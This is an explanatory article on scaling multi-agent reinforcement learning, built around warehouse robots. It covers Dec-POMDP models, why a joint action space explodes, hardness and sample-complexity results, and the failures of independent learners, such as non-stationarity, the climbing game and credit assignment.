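# Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to many agents, and how agents learn to communicate

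## Agents, observations, rewards and messages

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several decision-makers, called agents, learn at the same time by trial and error in a shared environment. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a single agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more. Researchers apply MARL to warehouse robots, search and rescue, air traffic and supply chains, and they test much of it on video games. The agents in a team usually see different things, so designers often give them a channel that passes one agent's output to another as input. The agents can then learn what to send and how to respond to what they receive.

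### One robot

A warehouse floor can be represented as a grid with one robot on it. The robot has to find shelves that customers have requested and carry them to a goal at the edge. It has five moves: stay, left, right, up and down. It lifts a requested shelf when it reaches the shelf's cell and sets it down when it reaches the goal.

This is a simplified version of RWARE, a standard simulated multi-robot warehouse for testing algorithms. According to *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), an RWARE robot perceives only the 3×3 block of cells around itself and earns a reward of 1 for delivering a requested shelf, after which it must find an empty spot to put the shelf back. RWARE robots have to turn to change direction, whereas the simplified robot can step sideways. The single-robot version in *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) has five actions,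 the same number as the simplified version: move forward, turn left, turn right, load or unload, and do nothing.

The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including the positions of the robot and every shelf, and which shelves customers want. The observation is the part of the state the robot perceives, here nine cells. At each time step the robot takes an action, the state changes, and the environment returns a reward, which in this warehouse is almost always 0.

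What the robot should maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is carrying a requested shelf four moves from the goal. If it drives straight there, it receives the reward of 1 on the fourth move, and the return is 0.9³, or 0.729. If it wastes one step first, the return drops to 0.656.

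A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, either a single action for each situation or a probability for each action. A robot with a 3×3 view needs memory to choose well, because a shelf it passed two steps ago is already out of sight. So its policy should depend on its history, the record of its observations and actions so far. Policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse, as Amato (2024) warns in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, although they do well when the rest of the history holds nothing useful.

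The action value, Q(h, a), is the return to expect after taking action a at history h and following the policy from then on. For the robot four moves from the goal, under the best policy, the action value of moving towards the goal is 0.729, of staying put 0.656, and of moving away 0.590. An agent that knows these numbers needs no other policy, since it can always take the action with the largest one. Q-learning, the simplest way to learn them, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one estimate after every move:

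Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α (r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a))

Here h′ is the history after the move, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate for moving towards the goal is 0.50, the move brings no reward, and the best estimate at the next cell is 0.80. The move gives a new value of 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so with α at 0.1 the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.522. A table of these values soon grows too large to store or fill, so current methods train a neural network to estimate them.

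Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each of the five moves. After some experience, the learning algorithm changes the network's weights so that moves followed by a high return become more probable. The trouble is noise: the same step to the left may precede a delivery in one episode and nothing at all in the next. Most methods therefore add a critic, a second network that estimates the return to expect from the current history, V(h). The policy (the "actor" in this arrangement) then learns from the gap between what happened and what the critic predicted:

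δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

If the critic values the current position at 0.60 and the next one at 0.75, and no reward arrives, δ is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.075. The move turned out slightly better than predicted, so training raises its probability. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, limits how far one round of updates can push an action's probability from what it was when the agent collected the data. This lets the algorithm reuse each batch several times without making the policy much worse.

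### Many robots

When n robots share the floor, they all move at once at each time step, and none can wait to see what the others choose. The environment responds to the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which combines all their moves. If two robots head for the same free cell, at most one can enter it, so the outcome of "move left" now depends on what the other robots do. Each robot has five actions, so two robots have 25 joint actions, and each further robot multiplies the count by five.

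The standard model for agents that can all see the full state is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, write it as (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}), where N is the number of agents, S is the set of states, Aᵢ is the set of actions for agent i, T is a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a joint action, and Rᵢ is the reward function for agent i. Whether agents share the same rewards can change how they behave. In the paper's example, two agents gather resources from a grid. If both receive the same reward for every item, their best plan is to split the items so as to finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for its own items, an agent may benefit from rushing for the items nearest its partner, and the whole job may take longer.

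In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a team of agents shares one reward, and each agent acts on its own partial observations. The shared reward suits a warehouse, because a company that wants shelves delivered does not care which robot delivers them. Formally, a Dec-POMDP is the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

- I is the set of n agents, here the robots.
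- S is the set of states, together with a probability distribution over starting states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions of agent i, here the five moves.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward to the whole team: 1 for every requested shelf that any robot delivers on that step.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, here everything its nine cells might contain.
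- O(a, s′, o) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o (one observation each) when joint action a has led to state s′.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends.
- γ is the discount factor. Normally either H or γ does the work of keeping the return finite, and with a finite H one can set γ to 1.

Notation for the model varies. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025), for example, leaves out the horizon and lets observations depend on the state alone. Game theorists call the model a partially observable stochastic game with common payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the two as one object under two names, with no theorem needed to connect them.

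A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a joint policy, made up of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps the agent's own history to its own action. Even a small problem has many joint policies. If two robots each have five moves and a one-bit observation (whether the requested shelf is in view), and an episode lasts three steps, each robot can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories. That allows 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic local policies per robot and about 6.1 billion joint policies for the pair. In general, the worst-case time to find an exact solution grows roughly doubly exponentially, while for a single agent that sees the full state it is polynomial in the size of the problem. Practical methods learn from samples and don't guarantee an optimum.

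### Who sees what, and when

An agent needs its history to act, but only the learning algorithm needs the reward, which it uses to evaluate and change the policy. Amato therefore treats the agent and the algorithm separately. The three standard arrangements differ in how much information the agent and the algorithm each get.

| Arrangement | Basis for each agent's action | What the learning algorithm sees |
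|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution (CTE) | Every agent's history, through one controller | All histories, actions and observations, and the team reward |
| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | The agent's own history only | All histories, actions and observations, the team reward, and often the true state |
| Decentralised training and execution (DTE) | The agent's own history only | That agent's history, action and observation, and the team reward |

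In the warehouse, CTE means that every robot reports to a central computer at every step and waits for orders, so it depends on a fast and reliable link. Under CTDE, the team usually learns in a simulator, where every robot's position is known, and each robot then uses its finished policy on the real floor. The critic can use the extra information because, as Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), only the policies run during execution, and they need only local observations. Amato warns, however, that too much central information can stop such methods from scaling, and that a critic based on the true state is unsound and can often hurt performance when agents have only partial views. Without a simulator or a shared training phase, only DTE remains, and the robots must learn on the job. Each robot still receives the team's reward, so a real warehouse would need some way to tell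 every robot about every delivery.

The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and he uses the term for any information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack when they act. By that standard, a method in which each robot learns only from its own experience counts as CTDE if all the robots train one shared network. Other researchers call such methods independent learning, so you can't tell from an algorithm's label alone what information it used.

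### Messages

A message is an output whose only effect is that other agents observe it. Game theorists call this assumption cheap talk, and *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) traces it to a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A message may still increase reward a great deal, but only through what the receivers do after observing it.

A message can be a discrete symbol, one of a fixed number the designer allows, or a vector of real numbers. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, most neural methods for learned communication assumed real-valued vectors, although physical networks carry discrete data at limited bandwidth.

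A Dec-POMDP can represent messages without extending the model. The designer adds the possible messages to the sender's actions and to the receivers' observations. If sending uses up a resource such as battery power, the reward includes a penalty for it, and the communication is no longer cheap talk. When messages are unpenalized, instant, noiseless and unlimited in size, the best strategy is for all agents to share all their observations at every step. The team can then do as well as a single controller that sees what they all see. Amato credits this result to Pynadath and Tambe (2002) and adds that sharing everything is usually intractable, which is why agents that learn to communicate must choose what to send.

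Robots can also inform one another without a channel. Nearby robots can see a robot parked at the mouth of an aisle, and may learn that this means the aisle is in use. Amato calls this implicit communication. A message has no effect if no other robot perceives it, but the parked robot would still be in the way and losing time. Readers of results therefore can't tell whether a team communicates just from whether it has a channel, since a team without one may be signalling through movement and a team with one may be ignoring it.

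A simple example of a channel has two agents and four doors. In each round one door, chosen uniformly at random, is open. The sender sees which door is open and sends a single symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a door. Both get a reward of 1 if the receiver picks the open door and 0 if not. This is a cooperative signalling game, which *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* treats as one of the simplest settings for studying communication. Written as a Dec-POMDP, in which agents act simultaneously, the game takes two time steps, with the sender sending the symbol in the first and the receiver picking a door in the second.

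A receiver that ignores the symbol wins a quarter of the time, whatever it does. With four symbols available, the pair can win every time if the sender uses a different symbol for each door and the receiver maps each symbol back to the right door. A code is a pair of mappings like these, one from what the sender knows to messages and one from messages to what the receiver does. This game has 24 perfect codes (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 ways to match symbols to doors), and all of them earn the same reward. An average reward well above 0.25 over many rounds shows that information is passing between the agents, because the receiver has no other way to learn which door is open.

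Warehouse robots have no such clean baseline. They can watch each other move and learn what usually happens on the floor, so a team with a channel may deliver more shelves for reasons unrelated to its messages. Anyone building such a team therefore has to work out how to train the agents as n grows and how to tell whether they are communicating.

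## Why one central learner cannot handle many agents

The obvious way to train a team is to treat it as a single agent, with a central learner that sees everything the robots see and chooses their joint action. The Q-learning update rule still applies, with h as the record of every robot's observations and moves and a as the joint action. Two robots have only 25 joint actions, but ten have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, and twenty have about 9.5 × 10¹³.

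The number of joint actions is the product of the sizes of the agents' individual action sets, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Theorists call this the curse of multiagents, or the curse of multiagency. In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) consider even ten agents with ten actions each prohibitive for methods that depend on the number of joint actions.

### Memory, search and experience

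A larger joint action set requires more memory, more time to search for the best joint action, and more experience to learn from. The table gives rough estimates for the warehouse robots, assuming four bytes per stored value and a computer that checks a billion joint actions per second.

| Robots | Joint actions | Memory for the values at one joint history | Time to find the largest value | Average tries to find a single winning joint action |
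|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 bytes | 25 nanoseconds | 13 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 39 MB | 0.01 seconds | 4,882,813 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 381 TB | 26 hours | 4.8 × 10¹³ |

Memory is the easiest of these problems to deal with. A neural network can take the joint action as an input and return one number, so its size hardly depends on the number of robots. A network with one output per joint action doesn't help much, because with ten robots and 64 units in the last hidden layer, the output layer alone needs 625 million weights.

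Finding the maximum is harder. Q-learning needs the largest value over joint actions at the next history for every update, and the team needs the maximum again each time it acts. A designer can instead use the best of a few sampled joint actions and accept the error. Policy gradient methods don't require this maximum, but a central policy still needs a compact way to assign a probability to each of the 9,765,625 joint actions.

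Changing the network or hardware does not reduce the amount of experience a central learner needs. Suppose ten robots play a one-step game in which each chooses one of five moves. Exactly one of the 5¹⁰ joint actions gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. Each failed try rules out one joint action but gives no clue about which of the others is correct, so a random search that never repeats a joint action needs (5¹⁰ + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 4.9 million.

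Real tasks are usually easier than this. If the reward in the same game were the number of robots that chose their correct move, the team could start from any joint action, try the four alternatives for one robot at a time, and find the best joint action in at most 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 tries. Both games have the same number of joint actions, so that number alone doesn't determine how much experience a team needs.

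### Partial observation is a separate difficulty

Even if every robot could see the whole floor, there would be just as many joint actions. The team's problem could be solved in time polynomial in its size, as with a single agent, but that size is exponential in the number of robots, n, because the problem's description includes a transition probability for every joint action.

Conversely, partial observation causes trouble when there are hardly any joint actions. Take two agents with two actions and two possible observations each, and an episode of four steps. There are only four joint actions. But each agent can face 15 observation histories, which gives it 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies and the pair 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. In general, with A actions, O observations and horizon H, Amato counts

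A^((O^H − 1)/(O − 1))

policies per agent, and raises that number to the power n for the team. A third agent would take the example from 2³⁰ to 2⁴⁵. A fifth time step would take it to 2⁶². Because some deterministic joint policy is always optimal, checking every one would in principle work, as *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) points out, but the numbers soon make it impractical.

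The number of policies only partly explains the difficulty. A central controller that saw both agents' observations would have 2¹⁷⁰ policies (four joint actions at each of 85 joint histories), far more than the separated pair has, yet its problem is easier. It can work backwards from the last step, picking the best joint action at each joint history separately. Separated agents can't do this, because an agent's action at one of its own histories is the same whatever its partner has seen. Each choice therefore affects several joint histories at once, and how good it is depends on what the partner does at each of them.

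### What the hardness theorem covers

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves the standard result. The problem is to decide, given a Dec-POMDP and a number K, whether any joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least K. For two or more agents, with a finite horizon shorter than the number of states, this problem is NEXP-complete.

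NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, even if those solutions are exponentially long. A problem is NEXP-complete if it is in NEXP and every other problem in NEXP can be translated into it. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and they most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The same question for a single agent with partial observations is in PSPACE, which is believed to be an easier class.

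The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a square grid of a given size can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which types may sit next to each other. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two squares at random and tells one agent the position of the first and the other agent the position of the second. Each agent then names a tile, and the team loses a point if the answers clash, for example if the agents name different tiles for the same square or a forbidden pair for neighbouring squares. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so the only way never to lose a point is for both to follow the same legal tiling of the entire grid. A controller that saw both squares would need only a legal pair of tiles for those two. The environment reveals the positions one bit at a time, so 40 steps are enough for a grid of 1,024 × 1,024,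 and a short problem description can therefore represent a puzzle with more than a million squares.

The theorem concerns exact planning with a known model, in the worst case. It holds even for two agents, so the hardness doesn't come from large teams or large joint action sets. It rules out an algorithm that is fast on every Dec-POMDP, but it doesn't show that a particular warehouse problem is hard. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that finding a nearly optimal policy is just as hard in the worst case.

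### How many samples an equilibrium takes

A learner doesn't know the model and has to gather information from experience. Theorists have studied how much experience this takes mostly in Markov games, where all agents see the state but each may have its own reward. When rewards differ, there may be no joint policy that is best for every agent, so the usual goal is to find an equilibrium.

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses independently and no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no agent can gain by deciding, before seeing the signal, to follow its own policy instead. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not every coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

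For example, suppose two robots must carry a heavy shelf together through one of two aisles. The team gets 10 if both choose the short aisle, 1 if both choose the long one, and 0 if they split up. Both choosing the short aisle and both choosing the long aisle are Nash equilibria, because a robot that switches alone brings the reward down to 0. If a shared coin toss sends both robots to the short aisle or both to the long one, the average reward is 5.5. A robot that ignored the coin while the other followed it could get at most 5, by always taking the short aisle. The coin toss is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because the robots' choices are linked.

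In the worst case, the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium grows at least exponentially with the number of agents. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) cites a lower bound of exp(Ω(n)) samples for n agents. This bound holds even for an approximate equilibrium of a one-step game with two actions per agent and payoffs that the learner observes without noise.

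The weaker target avoids this. Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm, V-learning, finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in a number of episodes of order

H⁵ S A / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, ε is the most that any agent could still gain by deviating, and A is the size of the largest single action set. For the warehouse robots A is 5, whether there are two of them or twenty. Song and colleagues obtained a bound of the same form independently.

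Each agent in V-learning stores one value per state, whereas joint Q-learning would store one value per state and joint action. At every state, the agent picks its move with an adversarial bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing repeatedly among a few options when only the chosen option's payoff is visible. The algorithm's guarantee holds even if an opponent sets the payoffs, so it still holds when the other agents keep changing their behaviour. Over time, each agent does about as well as it would have done with the best fixed move in hindsight. When this is true of all the agents, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents need shared random numbers to reproduce that average play because their choices in it are correlated.

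The bound still contains S, the number of states. On a floor with 100 cells, ten robots can stand in about 6.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, before counting any shelves. V-learning therefore avoids exponential growth in the number of joint actions, but the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of agents. Jin and colleagues also assume that every agent sees the full state, and leave partial observation out of scope.

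An equilibrium may also be a poor outcome for a team. If both robots keep taking the long aisle, they earn 1 when they could earn 10, and V-learning's guarantee doesn't exclude this. The problem is worse in the game with one winning joint action. Whenever two or more robots choose the wrong move, no robot can win by changing only its own move, so the joint action is a Nash equilibrium with a reward of 0. The game has 9,765,584 such equilibria and one winning equilibrium.

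The exponential lower bound is less relevant to teams than it seems, because it applies to games in which agents may have conflicting rewards. Song and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov potential games, a class that includes teams with one shared reward. It learns an approximate Nash equilibrium with a number of samples proportional to the sum of the action set sizes, which is 50 for ten robots with five actions each. Finding the team's best joint policy still takes many samples.

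Work from 2026 has extended the results on coarse correlated equilibria. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers Q-FTRL, an algorithm whose sample requirement also grows with the sum of the sizes of the action sets, and lists as an open question whether such methods can be improved to match the known lower bound. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considers agents that train in a simulator and must still do well if the real world differs somewhat from it. Earlier bounds for the standard version of this problem grew with the number of joint actions, while Wang's grows with the size of the largest single action set. However, Wang's bound grows faster as the horizon lengthens or the accuracy ε gets smaller. With ten steps, an accuracy of 0.5 and a large allowance for simulator error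 (a radius of 0.5), the new bound becomes smaller than the earlier ones at about seven robots, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) also addresses large numbers of states, with a bound that depends on the number of features in a linear model.

### What escapes the bound

All these worst cases allow arbitrary rewards and dynamics. Real tasks have structure, and some kinds of structure make them much easier to solve.

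A central learner can handle more agents when the team's reward splits into small parts. Suppose ten robots, each with five possible moves, stand along an aisle, and the team's action value is a sum of nine terms, each depending on the moves of two neighbours. Nine tables of 25 numbers can then store the whole action value. To find the best joint action, the learner works out the first robot's best reply to each of the second robot's moves, then the second robot's best reply to each of the third's, and so on. This takes about 230 evaluations, compared with 9,765,625 for checking every joint action. Researchers call the pattern of links between robots a coordination graph. The advantage disappears as more robots interact with one another, because the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the graph's width, which is roughly the number of robots that the learner must consider together.

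The problem is also easier when agents are independent. Goldman and Zilberstein studied teams in which no agent can affect another's movements or observations, and in which the observations of all the agents together reveal the state. Each agent then needs only its current local state and the time, not its history, and the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If the agents also have a single joint goal and every action carries the same penalty, each agent can plan its own quickest route, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time. These results don't apply to warehouse robots, because they block each other's way.

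A third kind of structure is symmetry. If it matters only how many agents take each action, not which ones, ten agents with five actions each have 1,001 combinations to consider, and twenty have 10,626. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) found that counting actions and observations makes the model small but makes the space of policies explode. The paper instead counts how many agents follow each policy. Twelve agents with eight possible policies each then have 50,388 joint policies to compare rather than 69 billion, and the computation is polynomial in the number of agents if everything else stays fixed. But the degree of that polynomial rises with the number of individual policies, which was already 32,768 in the four-step example above. The symmetry is also a strong assumption, because a robot beside the goal and a robot in a far aisle can't swap moves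 without changing the result.

Rewards with diminishing returns cover a wider range of problems, but the guarantee for them is weaker. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, use the example of drones that monitor traffic, where a second drone over the same road at the same time adds nothing. Their algorithm optimises one drone's policy, fixes it, and moves to the next. It takes polynomial time if the number of steps each drone remembers is fixed, but it needs to know the dynamics, and the drones must not affect one another's movements. For two or more drones, the guarantee is never better than half the optimal reward. If a road regains a third of its value in the first step after a visit and each drone remembers three steps, the guarantee is about 44% of the optimal reward, less a sampling error.

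In experiments with equal computing time, the algorithm did about as well as a policy gradient method for up to six drones and better from ten on. When the policy gradient method had twenty times the computing time, it did up to 6% better for teams of up to 15 drones but still did worse at 30.

In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) proved that a central planner can choose the agents' decision rules one at a time with no loss of quality, even though the agents later act simultaneously, provided that it judges each choice by the best outcome that can still follow. This reduces the computation for each planning step from doubly exponential to polynomial in the size of the planner's summary of the past. However, with n agents the planner takes n times as many steps, and the summary can still grow very large.

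On a standard two-agent problem with a tiger behind one of two doors, one method scored 170.91 over 100 steps, running on one processor core with a one-hour limit. An existing near-optimal solver scored 170.90, and two agents using independent Q-learning scored −165.42. Planners can evidently solve small problems over long horizons despite NEXP-hardness.

A simpler procedure, JESP, improves one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed, and stops when no agent can improve. It ends in a Nash equilibrium, which in the aisle example could be the long aisle. A policy network can also generate the joint action one robot at a time. This replaces one choice among 9,765,625 joint actions with ten choices among five moves, but every robot then needs to know the moves already chosen. None of these methods helps in the game with a single winning joint action. Nine correct moves earn nothing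 unless the tenth is also correct, so the team still needs about 4.9 million tries.

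## Training each agent separately

The simplest way to avoid the joint action is to give every robot its own learner. In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. With independent Q-learning, agent i repeats four steps:

1. It takes the action with the highest value at its current history hᵢ, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
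2. It receives the team's reward r and its own next observation.
3. It adds the action and the observation to its history, which gives hᵢ′.
4. It corrects one estimate with the same rule as a lone robot:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α (r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ))

The maximum is over the agent's own five moves. The other robots' moves don't appear in the update, but they affect r and the observation. As Amato explains, the learned value is therefore an average over what the teammates did during training. If the teammates stopped learning, agent i would face an ordinary single-agent problem whose hidden state includes the teammates' histories.

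Each robot stores five values per history, however many teammates it has. With 64 units in the last hidden layer, the output layer needs 320 weights per robot, or 3,200 for ten robots, compared with 625 million for a network with one output per joint action. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of the European carbon market, gives this linear growth in memory as a reason to prefer independent learning when observations are large.

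### Independent PPO

Independent PPO gives each agent a policy and a critic that depend only on its own observations. All agents act for a fixed number of steps with their current policies. Each agent then computes its prediction errors δ from its own critic and adds them up into an advantage, which estimates how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted:

A = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

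The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. The agent adjusts its policy to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. After a few passes over the batch, the agents discard it and collect another. Suppose c is 0.2, a robot turned left with probability 0.25, and the advantage was 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.30 lifts the objective from 0.5 to 0.6, and raising it further adds nothing.

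Clipping seems to matter a great deal for independent PPO. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested the method on combat scenarios from a video game. Without clipping, it did poorly on all six scenarios tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't fix this. They suggest that clipping blocks the large policy changes that disrupt teammates, though they did not measure this directly. Their agents also shared network weights, so they were not trained fully separately. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), by contrast, trains separate networks for each agent.

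### Non-stationarity

An agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Suppose a robot can use a narrow aisle or take a longer route worth 0.8. The aisle is worth 1 when it is clear and 0 when a teammate blocks it. Early in training the teammate blocks it half the time, so the aisle is worth 0.5 on average. Later the teammate learns another route and blocks the aisle only 10% of the time, which raises the average to 0.9. The robot's estimate of 0.5 was correct when the robot learned it but is now too low.

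Training on old data makes this worse. Deep Q-learning usually stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. This works for a single agent because the environment still responds to actions as it did before. With several learners, the buffer contains experience with teammates who have since changed their behavior. If half the robot's records of the aisle date from before the teammate changed, the robot estimates the aisle's value at 0.7 and takes the long route. More training on the same buffer won't correct the estimate.

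Amato notes that replay also makes training noisy when agents sample separately from their own buffers, because they learn from different episodes. Some early methods turned replay off for this reason. A simple fix is for all agents to index their records by episode and time step and use the same random seed, so that they always train on the same moments.

An agent's environment changes as its teammates update their policies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, proved that the change in its transition probabilities is at most about 1.4 times the square root of the change in its teammates' joint policy, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The divergences of independent policies add up, so ten teammates that each change by a given amount produce ten times the divergence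 of one, and the limit on the environment's change becomes about three times higher. To keep that limit fixed, each agent has to take smaller steps as the team grows. Limiting every agent's policy changes equally can be needlessly restrictive, because some agents, such as a robot working alone in a far corner, don't affect the others. Li and colleagues therefore train an additional network to decide how far each policy may move.

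Non-stationarity doesn't always prevent convergence. Amato considers it an open question when independent Q-learning converges, but independent policy gradient methods are guaranteed to reach a local optimum under mild assumptions if all agents update at the same time on the same fresh episodes. The agents' separate steps then together make up a gradient step on the team's return.

Non-stationarity typically appears in training curves as swings that don't settle. *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained charging stations to accept or reject electric vehicles. In heavy traffic, the curve for independent Q-learning stayed irregular even after many episodes. A learning rate that is too high can also make a curve irregular, so it helps to freeze every policy but one and continue training. If the remaining agent's curve settles, its teammates'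 learning was probably the cause.

Some failures show up only when agents are compared with random play. In *The Coordination Gap* (2026), independent Q-learners played a game in which the fair solution is to take turns winning. They coordinated worse than agents choosing at random, yet a conventional fairness score remained high for both. The paper's explanations include non-stationarity and that an agent that lets others win has to wait several episodes for its own turn, too long for these learners to link its restraint to the later win.

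### The climbing game

Agents can also converge smoothly on the wrong joint action. Claus and Boutilier (1998) illustrated this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with the climbing game, in which one agent picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell as their reward.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
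| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At first, each agent's partner chooses almost at random. The row agent's three actions then average (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.7 and (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.7, and the column agent's three actions average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents learn to prefer their third action, and the team earns 5.

From there, the agents in Claus and Boutilier's experiment improved slowly. While the column agent played column 3, the row agent learned that row 2 gives a reward of 6. With the row agent on row 2, the column agent then learned that column 2 gives 7, and both agents stayed with those actions. An agent that then tries its first action alone gets −30. Row 1 becomes the better choice only if the partner plays column 1 instead of column 2 more than 47% of the time.

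Policy gradient methods can stop even earlier. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) ran independent actor-critic agents on this game 50 times, and the agents converged to the joint action with a reward of 5. A single controller choosing both actions always found the one with a reward of 11. The independent agents probably didn't move on to the joint action with a reward of 6 because by then they had almost stopped trying their other actions.

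The resulting learning curve rises, perhaps in steps, and then flattens. This looks like successful training, but neither more episodes nor larger batches will help. The best check is to train a central learner on a version of the task small enough for it to handle, and compare the returns.

Independent learners have trouble coordinating mostly because of penalties for mismatched actions. In a game with two equally good joint actions and a reward of 0 for a mismatch, Claus and Boutilier's independent learners coordinated within about 50 rounds. In another game, Claus and Boutilier found that a harsher penalty for mismatches made agents less likely to reach an optimal joint action.

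### Noise from a shared reward

Each agent also has to work out how much it contributed to a reward that the whole team received. This is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the team grows.

Suppose the team's reward over some period is a sum of n independent parts, R = X₁ + … + Xₙ, one for each robot, and each part has variance σ². The variance of R is then nσ². If robot i switches to a better habit, its own part rises by Δ on average, however large the team is. To compare the two habits, the robot averages R over m periods of each. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 2nσ²/m. For Δ to be at least twice the standard error, the robot needs

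m = 8nσ²/Δ²

periods of each habit, which grows in proportion to n. If each robot delivers a shelf in about half of all periods, σ² is 0.25. If the better habit raises that chance by 0.1, a lone robot needs about 200 periods of each habit, a robot in a team of ten needs 2,000, and one in a team of a hundred needs 20,000. All the robots can learn from the same periods, so the team's total also grows like n and not like n².

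The parts may not be independent, for example because orders arrive in waves. If every pair of parts has a correlation of 0.1, the variance for ten robots is 19σ² instead of 10σ², and for a hundred robots it is 1,090σ² instead of 100σ².

*On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Bagnell and Ng, proves a worst-case version of this result. For algorithms that learn only from a global reward, the number of examples needed grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. With local rewards, it grows only logarithmically for some algorithms, so going from ten agents to a hundred doubles the number of examples needed instead of multiplying it by ten.

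This kind of noise slows training more as the team grows, and it makes results vary widely between episodes. Larger batches help here, unlike in the climbing game.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a related failure, the "lazy agent", in two-player grid games. One agent learns something useful first, and the other then learns to do nothing because its exploration hinders the first. For example, suppose a skilled robot delivers 0.10 shelves per step while its partner stays parked. When the partner explores, it delivers 0.01 and slows the skilled robot to 0.06. The team's rate falls from 0.10 to 0.07, so the partner learns to stay parked, even if two skilled robots could together deliver 0.16.

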